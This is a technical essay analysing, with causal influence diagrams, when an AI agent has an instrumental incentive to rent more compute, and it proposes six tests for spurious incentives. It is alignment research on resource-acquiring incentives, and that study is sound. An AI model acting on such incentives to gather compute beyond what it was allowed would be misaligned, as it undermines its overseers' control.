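Hammond and colleagues' definition does not allow compute to limit directly which policy the agent can use. An arrow into a decision-rule node may come only from another mechanism variable, and compute is an object-level variable because the agent's own action affects how much of it there is. The answering rule may depend on the renting rule and on $\Theta_C$, which describes how compute responds to renting, but not on the compute the agent actually gets. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also describes these arrows as coming from other mechanisms. It defines interventions that replace a rationality relation,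 which an analyst can use to study what happens if a developer upgrades the agent's computer, but not whether the agent has a reason to buy an upgrade, because the intervention comes from outside the model.

The definition allows a workaround for part of the difficulty. If the agent sees its budget when it answers, a rule for answering consists of two tables, one for each budget. The relation can select the best pair in which the first table belongs to $\mathcal{P}_{\text{small}}$ and the second to $\mathcal{P}_{\text{large}}$. The agent then scores 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the compute it has, even if the rental sometimes fails, and renting gains it 0.3 before the price is subtracted. But the arrow from compute to the answer looks like an ordinary information link, and the minimal reduction would delete it, so the analyst has to remember that the usual deletions don't apply.

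The workaround is less natural when compute shapes a rule in advance. A developer might use the compute budget once, on training, and then deploy a program that has no record of it. An information link from the training budget to each later answer would wrongly show the program observing the budget. An arrow from the budget into the rule node would correctly show that the budget affects which program exists.

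Allowing the arrow would require deleting a clause from the definition and making the amount of compute an input to the rationality relation. Hammond and colleagues fix every rule and parameter before working out the probabilities of the object-level variables, but here the answering rule would not be fixed until the agent had its compute. A solution would therefore have to specify an answering rule for each amount of compute. The proofs of the relevance tests would also need checking, because they use a graph in which mechanism nodes have no parents. And the answer must not affect the compute that its rule depends on, or the diagram would contain a loop.

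*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a looser definition. It requires each object-level variable to have a single mechanism parent but does not restrict what may point into a mechanism, so an arrow from compute to the rule is allowed as long as it creates no loop. The incentive tests do not carry over, however. MacDermott and colleagues stress that their models are not influence diagrams, because they assign probabilities to the decision instead of leaving it open.

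The more recent framework of Benthall and Lujan lets a decision's parents restrict it. Their constraint $\Gamma_D$ lists the allowed actions for each combination of parent values, and a rule is legal if it always picks an allowed action. This works well for a household that can't spend more than it has. It can't express the limit on the one-input agent, because $\Gamma_D$ restricts actions separately for each combination of parent values, while a compute limit applies to the rule as a whole. The one-input agent can report "same" for every pair of bits, or "different" for every pair. The constraint would therefore have to allow both reports for all four pairs, and it would then also allow the rule that compares the bits.

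Their model of costly memory also puts no penalty on calculation. The agent chooses how accurately to store its estimate of its income, and separately chooses how to update that estimate from each new observation. Greater accuracy carries a penalty, but the update can be any function of the stored estimate and the observation, however hard it is to compute.

### Separating how an agent should decide from how it does

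Compute should change how the agent decides without being a fact that the agent reasons from. Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams already contain an arrow that works roughly this way. Gal and Pfeffer designed these networks for agents that reason about each other's thinking, including opponents who don't play optimally. A network consists of several influence diagrams, called blocks, each describing one way of seeing or making a decision. A special "Mod" node determines which block an agent uses for a given decision. The Mod node is a parent of the decision but not an observation, since the agent's strategy doesn't specify what to do for each of the node's values.

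Solving the network gives two strategies for each decision. The best-response strategy is what the agent should do given its beliefs, and the actually played strategy is what it will do according to the model. The two are the same for a rational agent. In one example, a baseball manager thinks he has a 0.3 probability of giving in to social pressure at the second pitch, and he takes this into account when deciding what to do at the first.

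Another example has the same structure as renting compute. A toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising makes its executives overconfident about sales, so an arrow runs from the first decision to the Mod node for the second, which switches the company to a biased block. (Gal and Pfeffer conclude that the company should not advertise, but the payoffs they print favour advertising and increasing production, by 28 to 15.)

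In the model of the formula agent, a limit on compute replaces the bias. The decision whether to rent affects compute, and compute affects a Mod node that selects one of two blocks. Each block has its own fixed rule for answering, which is right 60% of the time in the small-budget block and 90% of the time in the large-budget block. The best-response strategy is to answer every formula correctly, and the strategy actually played falls short of this by 0.4 in the small-budget block and 0.1 in the large-budget block. The agent takes the actual accuracies into account when deciding whether to rent, so it rents at a price of 0.1.

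Gal and Pfeffer show how to convert any network into an ordinary influence diagram with one or more agents. Each decision becomes a decision node for the best response and an ordinary variable for what the agent actually does. The minimal reduction deletes only links into decisions, and the Mod node points into the ordinary variable, so the path from renting to the reward stays in place.

The converted diagram is therefore another way to impute a policy, and ordinary influence diagrams can express everything that networks can. The advantage of networks is that they show the best response next to the fallible rule, so a reader can see how much of the agent's behaviour the analyst has assumed. The analyst still has to get the accuracies from somewhere else, and the agent has to know them. If the larger computer raised the agent's accuracy only to 0.65, an agent that expected 0.9 would pay 0.1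 to rent it and net 0.55, less than the 0.6 it would have got without renting.

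## Deciding who chooses how much to think

Adding a solver's report to the diagram makes the larger computer worth 0.3 to the formula agent, and so does limiting the agent's policies. Under either repair, the agent must still decide whether to rent the computer, and the analyst usually assumes that it makes this metalevel decision perfectly and without effort. The calculations for the formula agent below follow from published definitions but are unpublished. The sorting of published approaches by whether they treat compute as a variable, a price or a limit is also unpublished.

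### Thinking about whether to rent

Suppose that thinking about whether to rent reduces the agent's utility by 0.05, and that an agent that never considers the question stays on the small budget. At a rental price of 0.1, the repaired diagram gives the agent 0.8, as before. The agent actually gets 0.75, but the diagram has no utility node that subtracts the 0.05. Renting is still worthwhile, since the agent would otherwise get 0.6. At a price of 0.27, the diagram gives 0.63 for renting, but an agent that thinks the question through and then rents gets 0.58, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by never considering it. The diagram makes this error at every price between 0.25 and 0.30.

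The analyst can add an earlier decision about whether to think about renting, and attach the 0.05 to it:

```
Consider renting (D0) ───► Rent (D1) ───► Compute (C) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R)
          │
          ▼
   Cost of thought
```

If $D_1$ remains an ordinary decision node, the best rule there doesn't require thinking. The optimal agent skips the thinking, rents anyway and nets 0.8, while a real agent that skips it stays at 0.6. The analyst can correct this by imposing a rule at $D_1$ that the agent rents only if it has considered the question. The choice at $D_0$ is then between the right values, 0.75 and 0.6, but the agent makes that choice without having to think. If that choice also takes thought, the analyst needs another node above $D_0$.

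However many levels are added, the diagram leaves out the resources used by the topmost optimiser, because resource use counts only if it is part of the utility $\mathcal{U}$, and the maximisation over policies has no node. The analyst could impose a fixed rule on the top decision too, but then the diagram would have no decision left to apply the incentive tests to.

Sometimes a bound on the missing costs is enough. If the first level of thought costs 0.05 and each further level costs a fifth as much as the one below, the total is $0.05 + 0.01 + 0.002 + \dots = 0.0625$. At a price of 0.1, renting gains the agent 0.2 before these costs, so it stays worthwhile however many levels the analyst adds. If every level costs 0.05, four levels use up the whole gain. Thorstad (2022) gives some reason to doubt that the costs shrink, arguing in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* that the cost of solving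 such a problem rises rapidly as levels are added, while the benefit soon diminishes.

### Attempts to stop the regress

Economists have worried about this regress for decades. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with a question from Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes without paradox. Lipman starts with a set of actions and adds every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about them, such as doing a calculation. The agent may be unsure about these new options too, so Lipman adds the ways of resolving that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and repeats the process. He proves that it reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which another round adds nothing, although reaching it can take more steps than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. The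 agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best. Lipman stresses that the modeller constructs the sequence and the agent doesn't have to think through it.

The fixed point answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is little help in drawing a diagram, because a set built this way will not generally fit into finitely many nodes with finitely many values. Thorstad also objects that as these hierarchies get longer, they look less like problems that limited agents face. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) instead accepts a suboptimal choice at the highest level. That is realistic, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) refers to optimal policies, so the definition does not cover a top-level decision made by rule of thumb.

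The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that agents should maximise expected utility after allowing for what they lose by deliberating, and called this "type II" rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian examine one interpretation, in which the agent carries out the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision. They object that finding this combination may take an extremely large amount of computation.

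Suppose the formula agent's solver tries assignments one at a time, returns yes if it finds one that works, and returns no if it stops without finding one. The best deliberation for a satisfiable formula is to try a satisfying assignment first. For any other formula, it is to stop immediately and return no. A type II agent on this reading therefore needs at most one trial per formula and is always right. If the small budget covers one trial, the larger budget is worth 0 again. The agent has accounted for the computation used to try assignments, but not for the computation needed to find out which one to try, where all the difficulty lies.

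To avoid this, the agent has to choose each computation on the basis of what it believes before seeing the result. A metalevel Markov decision process works this way. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, write it as

$$M_{\text{meta}} = (\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{A}, T_{\text{meta}}, r_{\text{meta}}).$$

The states $\mathcal{B}$ are the agent's possible beliefs. The actions $\mathcal{A}$ are computations, plus an action that stops thinking. $T_{\text{meta}}$ gives the probability that a computation changes one belief into another. The reward $r_{\text{meta}}$ is negative for each computation. When the agent stops thinking, the reward is the expected utility of the best action given its current belief.

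The formula agent could start with a belief of 0.5 that the formula is satisfiable. Running a solver with an accuracy of 0.9 changes this to 0.9 or 0.1. If running the solver reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent expects 0.8 from running it before answering and 0.5 from answering immediately. The agent acts on its belief, and the state doesn't include the formula, so the agent can't read the right answer directly from the state.

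The agent still has to choose among computations, and Callaway and colleagues say that choosing optimally is computationally intractable. A common shortcut is to treat each computation as if it were the last. This undervalues thinking when several steps are useful only together. In their example, an emergency manager simulates a tornado's effect on a city and may be able to rule out an evacuation after two simulations but not after one.

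Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that dividing time among several problems is NP-complete, even if the agent can predict exactly how much each extra hour will achieve. The task becomes tractable if every extra hour on a problem achieves less than the last, but they note that algorithms often have a setup phase that produces no improvement.

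Even a small final choice can require a lot of computation. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent that knows how a signal is generated and has to act on it. Under a standard conjecture, unless one action is best in every state of the world, no efficient method finds the best action for every way of generating signals, even with only two possible signals. An analyst can treat the top decision as needing almost no computation when one option is best whatever happens, because a fixed program can return that option. This is the case, for example, when the larger computer is free to rent and is never worse.

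Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, do include a cost for the top step. They divide the total time into

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm},$$

where $t_e$ is the time spent solving the problem, $t_m$ the time spent planning how to solve it, and $t_{mm}$ the time spent working out the best division. If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the agent should plan until another second of planning saves only one second of solving.

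They also consider an agent that can stop solving at any time. In one model, its answer is worth $1 - e^{-kt_e}$ after $t_e$ seconds of solving, and each second subtracts $c$ from that value. The best solving time is then $\ln(k/c)/k$. With $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, this is 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling $c$ reduces the best solving time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

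Horvitz and Breese set $t_{mm}$ to a constant 0.01 seconds, which covers solving these equations but not finding out $k$ and $c$. A constant doesn't change the best solving time, but it can determine whether the agent should start at all. At the higher cost, the agent would do better not to start if the top step took more than about 0.27 seconds. The 0.05 that the formula agent spends on considering a rental has the same effect.

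### Choosing a program instead of a thought

Russell and Subramanian move the choice from the agent to its designer. Their standard, bounded optimality, asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility when it runs program $l$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. The policy set is restricted to these programs, and a slow program is judged by what it does while the environment keeps running. All of the program's thinking, at any level, uses time on $M$ and so affects the score.

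At a rental price of 0.1, the best program for the formula agent rents every time without considering the question and nets 0.8. A program that thinks first nets 0.75. Now suppose the price is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and that thinking allows the program to rent only at the lower price. Always renting and never renting both average 0.6, while thinking first averages

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.05 = 0.65.$$

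The best program now thinks about renting. It didn't have to decide whether to be that sort of program, so the regress ends for the agent. The designer still has to find the program, and that search is not part of the score. Russell and Subramanian had not found the best chess program for a PC with eight megabytes of memory, for example. They could calculate the best sequence of neural networks to run in a simpler case, a simulated mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, that sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network without extra compute.

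Halpern and colleagues let the agent itself choose a Turing machine, an idealised computer program, and reduce the agent's utility according to the program's complexity. In one example, the agent has to say whether a number is prime. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if its program takes more than $2^{20}$ steps. An agent that expects every reliable test to exceed that limit is therefore better off passing.

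If the agent chooses the program after seeing the number, it again gets the answer without working it out, because the best program for a prime number simply prints "prime". Halpern and colleagues avoid this by allowing logical uncertainty about whether a program's output is right and how long it will run. Even if the penalty for computation includes the difficulty of finding the program, the agent still compares all the programs and their penalties without effort.

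They also describe agents that lose no utility by computing but can have only a limited number of internal states. In one simulation, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 or −1, depending on a hidden condition that occasionally changes. An agent that was always told the condition could average 0.5. A program with two states averaged more than 0.15, and one with five states averaged more than 0.4.

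### A variable, a price or a limit

These approaches can all show that thinking is useful, but they give compute different roles:

| Approach | What is chosen | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Type II rationality | A deliberation for each decision | Price |
| Dividing time between planning and solving | The time for each | Price per second |
| Metalevel Markov decision process | The next computation, or stopping | Price per computation |
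| Turing machine with a complexity charge | A program | Price |
| Bounded optimality | A program for a given machine | Fixed limit |
| Program with a limited number of states | How the program changes state | Fixed limit |
| Formula agent with a rental decision | Whether to rent | Variable the agent can change |

An agent that is penalized for computation chooses how much to use. A directed path can run from this choice through the computation to the reward, so the agent can have an ICI on its own use of compute. It has a reason to think for longer or to stop sooner, but the model gives it no way to get a faster machine or lower the penalty per step. Halpern and colleagues say that buying a more powerful computer can raise expected utility once a model includes computation. That compares the agent's expected utility with and without the computer. To show an incentive to buy one, the analyst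 has to add the purchase as a decision that affects the penalty for running each program.

An agent can have no incentive to relax a fixed limit even when it would benefit from a looser one. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities, and can save at most 2.5. With a sixth hour, it could save 4 by working only on the third city. The extra hour is worth 1.5, three times the average for the first five, but the company can't move the deadline, just as Mr Jones can't control the weather, though he would gain from doing so. If the company could pay the drivers to start later, the deadline would become a variable and an ICI on it would be possible.

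An analyst may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which of these descriptions is right. Halpern and colleagues point out that an agent given a suitable penalty for each internal state chooses the same program as it would if the number of states were limited. To decide between the descriptions, the analyst has to find out what the agent's actions can change.

A system with a fixed machine can also use other computers. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, a rented server can be part of the environment. A program on the small machine sends the server a formula and receives a verdict. The machine $M$ stays fixed, but the program's actions determine how the server is used, so bounded optimality is compatible with an incentive to rent.

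### Training process or running system

A decision node can stand for either of two optimisers, the training process that selects a policy before deployment or the running system, which may deliberate about each case. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that discussions of metareasoning usually describe the best solution but neglect whether evolution or development found it beforehand or the agent finds it as it runs.

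The two optimisers use different resources. To teach a system when to stop thinking, Callaway and colleagues ran 500 rounds of optimisation with 2,500 simulated decisions in each, or 1.25 million in all. The resulting policy scored at most 5.19% below the best possible one. The reward subtracts a penalty for each computation the running system makes before it answers, but does not count the resources used in training. Russell and Subramanian also place the learning algorithm outside the agent in their account of how to learn a good program.

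For the formula agent, the accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 could describe a solver that becomes more accurate when it searches for longer on a larger computer. They could equally describe two systems that answer instantly, one trained on a small budget and one on a large one. The solver can gain by renting compute before it answers. The trained system can't gain by obtaining more compute for its own training, because that training finished before it acted. The developer had a reason to increase the training budget, but that decision belongs to a separate node. The system could have an incentive on training compute only if its actions affected a later training run and its utility depended on the result.

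Training can also settle whether the running system rents compute. If the decision node stands for the training process, an ICI on rented compute means that renting contributes to the reward of the policies that ideal training would select. The trained system might then rent by habit, without weighing the price. If training settles the question once, at a cost of 0.05, and the system then answers 1,000 formulas, the cost is 0.00005 per formula. Renting is then worthwhile at almost any price below 0.3, including 0.27, where a system that had to think about each rental would lose by renting.

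If the price later rises to 0.5, a system that still rents out of habit nets 0.4, while one that reconsiders and decides not to rent nets 0.55.

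## Testing whether a restored incentive is real or spurious

The repaired diagrams give the formula agent an incentive to rent a larger computer, but the analyst introduced it, either by adding a solver's report or by limiting the rules the agent can use. The incentive might therefore be spurious, meaning that it comes from how the diagram was drawn and the modelled agent doesn't have it. Six tests help show whether it is spurious. Five need only the model, and the last needs experiments on the system itself. This set of tests and the calculations for the formula agent are unpublished.

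Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use the diagram in which renting is the only decision and the answer is an ordinary variable. In this diagram, the answer is correct with probability 0.6 on the small budget and 0.9 on the large one.

### Test 1: hold the answer fixed and vary compute

The test is to hold the formula and the answer fixed, change compute from small to large, and see whether the reward changes. If the formula is "($p$ or $q$) and not $p$", the reward is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, whatever the amount of compute. Compute then affects the reward only through the answer, as it should for an agent that uses compute to think.

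Suppose a modeller leaves the answer out of the calculation and draws an arrow straight from compute to the reward, with an expected reward of 0.6 on the small budget and 0.9 on the large one. The larger computer is still worth 0.3, and the difference in the formula for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) is still 0.3, so neither number reveals the shortcut. Holding the answer fixed reveals it, because the reward still rises by 0.3 with the larger budget. The shortcut causes trouble when the task changes. If a person starts typing in the answers, the agent in this model keeps renting compute for 0.1, although its computer no longer does anything useful.

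Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that an ICI corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that runs through a given variable. This effect includes every route from compute to the reward, so the analyst has to check separately that compute affects the reward only through the answer.

A change in reward sometimes reflects a real incentive rather than a drawing error. A developer might give extra reward for longer reasoning during training, or a larger computer might earn more reward by finishing before a deadline. The arrow is then correct, but the agent would have the incentive even if thinking never improved an answer. To tell these cases from the shortcut, the analyst has to check what the grader computes. The rental fee should stay out of the calculation, since it lowers total utility whatever the answer is.

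### Test 2: make the answering rule perfect

Replacing the fallible rule with $s(F)$, which gives the right answer to every formula, makes accuracy 1 on both budgets and lowers the value of the larger computer from 0.3 to 0. The path test still reports an ICI on compute, because the graph hasn't changed.

A fall to 0 doesn't make the incentive spurious. It confirms that the incentive came from mistakes that compute would have prevented. If some value is left, it came from somewhere else. The analyst can see how much by introducing the perfect rule gradually. Suppose that it takes over with probability $q$ and the fallible rule answers the rest of the time. The gain from the larger computer is then

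$$[q + 0.9(1-q)] - [q + 0.6(1-q)] = 0.3(1-q),$$

which shrinks steadily to 0. If the grader also pays a bonus of 0.05 for using the large budget, the gain is $0.3(1-q) + 0.05$, and the 0.05 that remains at $q = 1$ has nothing to do with better answers.

In the diagram with a solver's report, a "perfect" replacement rule must be able to use everything that follows from the formula, including the true answer. The agent already makes the best possible use of the report, so the best rule that relies on the report would leave the value at 0.3. The replacement rule must not use facts that the agent cannot deduce. The agent that waits for three laboratory results cannot deduce the patient's condition from what it has seen so far, so waiting still raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.85 under the best rule, and the test removes the value of thinking but not the value of new evidence.

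### Test 3: check whether the small budget is already enough

If the agent receives only formulas with three variables, each formula has just eight assignments of true and false, so a small budget that covers a thousand trials is enough to settle every formula. Accuracy is then 1 on both budgets, and the model has no ICI on compute, although its graph is unchanged and still admits one.

The opposite extreme has the same effect. With 300 variables and few satisfying assignments, trying assignments one by one almost never finds a satisfying one on either budget, so both accuracies stay near 0.5. The analyst therefore needs the accuracies for tasks the system will actually face, at budgets it could have.

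Published measurements include both rising and flat curves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens (word fragments that a language model reads and writes) used per attempt, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount. If the formula agent gained 0.05 from every doubling, going from 1 unit of compute to 2 would add 0.05, but going from 100 units to 101 would add only about 0.0007. Whether the returns look exhausted therefore depends on how much extra compute the agent is offered at once.

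On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. The formula agent faces both conditions, because it can quickly check a "yes" by putting the assignment it found into the formula, but nobody knows an equally quick check that works for every "no".

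Task difficulty also matters. The Decoder reports that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. A budget that is more than enough for the shortest tasks can be useless for the longest, so a flat curve on one set of tasks doesn't show that the curve would be flat on another.

### How often the graph overestimates

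Everitt and colleagues admit in the 2019 paper that their graphical tests can overestimate incentives, because some probability distributions don't produce an incentive that the graph permits. But they cite Meek (1995), *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, as showing that almost all distributions do produce it.

Meek's theorem is about independence. A distribution is "faithful" to a graph if its variables are independent only where d-separation implies it. Once the graph and the number of values of each variable are fixed, a model is a list of probabilities. Two variables can be independent without d-separation only if those probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. The solutions to each such equation take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square, and there are only finitely many equations. A model whose probabilities are drawn at random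 from a smooth distribution is therefore faithful with probability 1.

This result doesn't cover incentives, but Everitt and colleagues add that it "could likely be adapted" to them. An adaptation looks feasible for diagrams with one decision. For a fixed deterministic policy and alternative action, the difference in the ICI formula is a polynomial in the model's probabilities and utilities. If there is a path from the decision through the variable to utility, the polynomial is nonzero for a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before, so it isn't zero everywhere. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and exact ties between them are as rare as the other coincidences. So almost every choice of numbers would produce an ICI wherever the graph has such a path. This sketch is unpublished, and it requires every number in the model to be free to vary.

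That requirement is a problem for resources with saturating returns. The ICI disappears only when the formula agent is equally accurate with the small budget and the large one. If an analyst picks the two accuracies at random, the probability that they are equal is zero, so the reply holds. But a solver that tries every assignment reaches an accuracy of 1 and stays there, so any two budgets beyond that level give equal accuracies and the ICI disappears.

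Suppose the formulas have ten variables, so the solver needs at most 1,024 trials, and two budgets are drawn at random between 1 trial and $2^{20}$, about a million. The probability that both budgets cover 1,024 trials is about 0.998. Drawing the accuracies at random therefore produces an incentive with probability 1, but drawing the budgets at random produces none at least 99.8% of the time. The meaning of "almost all" depends on which numbers are varied, and for a real computer the budget is the more natural choice.

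Later work on faithfulness supports this caution. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) extend Meek's result to all Bayesian networks on a given graph. They show that a faithful network stays faithful under any small enough change, and that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful network faithful. But they warn that the result doesn't automatically carry over to restricted classes of networks. Their examples of unfaithful networks include some with deterministic variables or relations, and a solver that always finishes is also deterministic.

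If returns shrink without ever reaching zero, the reply is correct but doesn't help much. On the curve $a(c) = 1 - 0.5 \cdot 2^{-c}$, one more unit of compute always adds something, but it adds less than 0.01 once the agent has five units. This is the case for 16 of the 21 whole-number starting points from 0 to 20.

Meek suggested that the interesting problems in learning graphs from data concern near violations of faithfulness. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), which is about the same learning problem, sets out stronger assumptions. Each has a positive constant, and setting the constant to 0 gives ordinary faithfulness or something very close to it. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) measures the share of models that fail such an assumption for a given constant. In its simulations, that share grows considerably with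 the number of cycles in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

The same idea works for incentives. If the analyst ignores gains below 0.01, the accuracies too close to the diagonal to matter fill $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%, of the square. With a threshold of 0.1, they fill 19%. Neither figure describes a particular system, but together they show how the share depends on the smallest incentive the analyst cares about, which a volume of zero does not show.

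### Test 4: compare the gain with the price

At a rental price of 0.4, the agent nets 0.5 if it rents and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it never rents. The ICI formula compares that 0.6 with the 0.9 the agent would get if compute behaved as though the agent had rented. The 0.9 excludes the fee because the fee follows from the decision to rent, and the formula changes only what happens through compute. The difference of $-0.3$ is nonzero, so the model has an ICI on compute even though the agent never acquires it.

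An ICI here means that the agent would take the larger computer if it were free. To predict whether the agent will rent it, the analyst has to compare the gain of 0.3 with the price. The sign of the difference in the ICI definition also helps, although the definition ignores it. At a price of 0.1 the agent rents the computer, and the difference is $+0.3$ because losing it would hurt the agent. At 0.4 the agent doesn't rent, and the difference is negative because having the computer would help.

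Where the analyst attaches the fee changes these numbers. If the agent pays on booking, the fee belongs to the decision to rent. If the provider bills for whatever is running, the fee belongs to compute, and the formula includes it:

| Price | What the agent does | Difference if the fee follows from renting | Difference if the fee follows from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rents | $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ | $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ |
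| 0.3 | Either, as both net 0.6 | 0.3 or $-0.3$ | $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ |
| 0.4 | Doesn't rent | $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ | $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ |

With metered billing at 0.3, the ICI vanishes because the benefit of better answers exactly offsets the larger bill. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, in which opening a window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at the same temperature. At 0.4 the ICI returns, but as an incentive to keep compute small. Reporting only "an ICI on compute" therefore doesn't distinguish between an agent that buys compute, one that wants it but finds it too expensive, and one that avoids it.

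### Test 5: split compute into its parts

An analyst could replace the compute node with three nodes for chips, clock speed and cache (a small, fast memory). If each goes up when the agent rents and has its own arrow to the answer, the path test finds three ICIs on hardware where there was one. Adding a node for the power supply produces a fourth. A long list of incentives to acquire resources may therefore result only from drawing the hardware in detail.

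Adding up the three effects doesn't help either. If accuracy is 0.9 when all three parts are large and 0.6 otherwise, holding back any one part lowers the reward by 0.3, and the effects add up to 0.9. If any one large part is enough for an accuracy of 0.9, holding back one makes no difference, and the effects add up to 0. In both models, renting gains the agent 0.3 before the fee. The sum is right when each part adds 0.1 to accuracy regardless of the others, but real hardware rarely works that way, since fast chips are of little use while they wait for data.

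The analyst can avoid the problem by changing all the parts at once, so that each behaves as though the agent had not rented. The reward then drops by 0.3 in every version, and the analyst can compare a detailed diagram with a simple one.

The parts of compute, such as chips and clock speed, should replace the compute node instead of joining it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises modellers to choose variables that someone can measure and set, and that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Total compute is not logically independent of its parts, because it can't be small when all of them are large.

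### Test 6: change how much compute helps and watch the system

A model can pass all five tests and still describe a system that doesn't exist. Kenton and colleagues provide a way to check a diagram by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

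Their procedure uses mechanised graphs, in which every variable has an extra parent that sets how it responds to its causes. It has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, and make sure that it is possible to measure and change both each variable and its mechanism.
2. Look for arrows. To see whether $W$ affects $V$, hold everything else fixed, change $W$, and see whether $V$ changes. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
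3. Wherever the mechanism of $W$ affects the mechanism of $V$, stop $W$ from influencing anything downstream and repeat the experiment. If the mechanism of $V$ still responds, $W$ may matter for its own sake.
4. Now stop $V$ from influencing anything downstream instead. If its mechanism still responds, $V$ wasn't adapting because of its consequences, and the arrow doesn't count. An arrow that passes both checks is called "terminal".
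5. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of $W$ to that of $V$, label $W$ a utility and $V$ a decision. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent, and all other variables are ordinary.

In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and the cheese has a 0.9 probability of being on the right. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it switches sides. It also switches if the ice begins sending it the wrong way most of the time, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese. So the mouse's position is a means to the cheese, which is the utility.

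The test for the formula agent changes the solver's quality while keeping the price at 0.1 and the small-budget accuracy at 0.6. If the new solver's large-budget accuracy is 0.65 instead of 0.9, renting nets 0.55, which is less than the small budget's 0.6. An agent that rents to get better answers should then stop once it has learned of the change. If the large-budget accuracy is 0.75, renting nets 0.65 and the agent should continue.

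The cuts in the third step show why the agent rents. If every answer earns 0.5, right or wrong, the agent should stop renting and stop responding to the solver's quality. If accuracy is 0.6 on both budgets and the agent still pays for the larger one, it has some incentive other than getting better answers. This is the experimental counterpart of holding the answer fixed in the model.

The competing diagrams make different predictions about the highest price at which the agent rents:

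| Diagram | Half the formulas can be satisfied | 70% can be satisfied | Half can be satisfied, but the larger budget no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an optimal answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solver's report as an observation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fixed rule for the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A set of policies for each budget | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Arrow straight from compute to the reward | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

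When half the formulas can be satisfied, three different models of thinking give the same threshold for renting the larger budget, and so does the shortcut of rewarding compute directly. Changing the mix of formulas separates some of them. When 70% can be satisfied and the price is 0.25, only an agent with a fixed answering rule or a direct reward for compute rents. At 0.19, an agent that treats the solver's report as evidence also rents, but one that must give the same answer to every formula it hasn't settled doesn't. If the larger budget is then made useless, only the agent with the direct reward still rents it.

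An agent can't respond to a change it knows nothing about. Kenton and colleagues assume the experimenters change the mechanism in every trial and wait until the system has finished learning. If a trained policy no longer learns, they treat the training process as the agent. The experimenters then have to retrain the system on the worse solver to see whether renting changes.

The proof that the procedure recovers the right diagram also assumes that agents choose optimally after every change and always break ties the same way. Assuming this of the answering step would bring back the original problem, because an optimal answerer is right on any budget, so the choice to rent would never respond to the solver. The experiment doesn't need the assumption. It can also show whether the answer is a decision, since only a decision would adapt if the designers reversed the grader. But adapting wouldn't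 show that the decision is optimal.

In the same paper, Kenton and colleagues question how far analysts can trust incentive tests on graphs. The redesigned content recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks and has no ICI on the user's later opinions. But they point out that if the designers train the click predictor on past user data, a change in how users react to posts changes the predictor, and through it the recommender's policy. The diagram is the same whether or not the predictor works this way. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if nothing affects the mechanisms of the ordinary variables. A fixed answering rule meets this condition if it is a finished solver program, but not if the designers retrain the solver whenever the grader changes.

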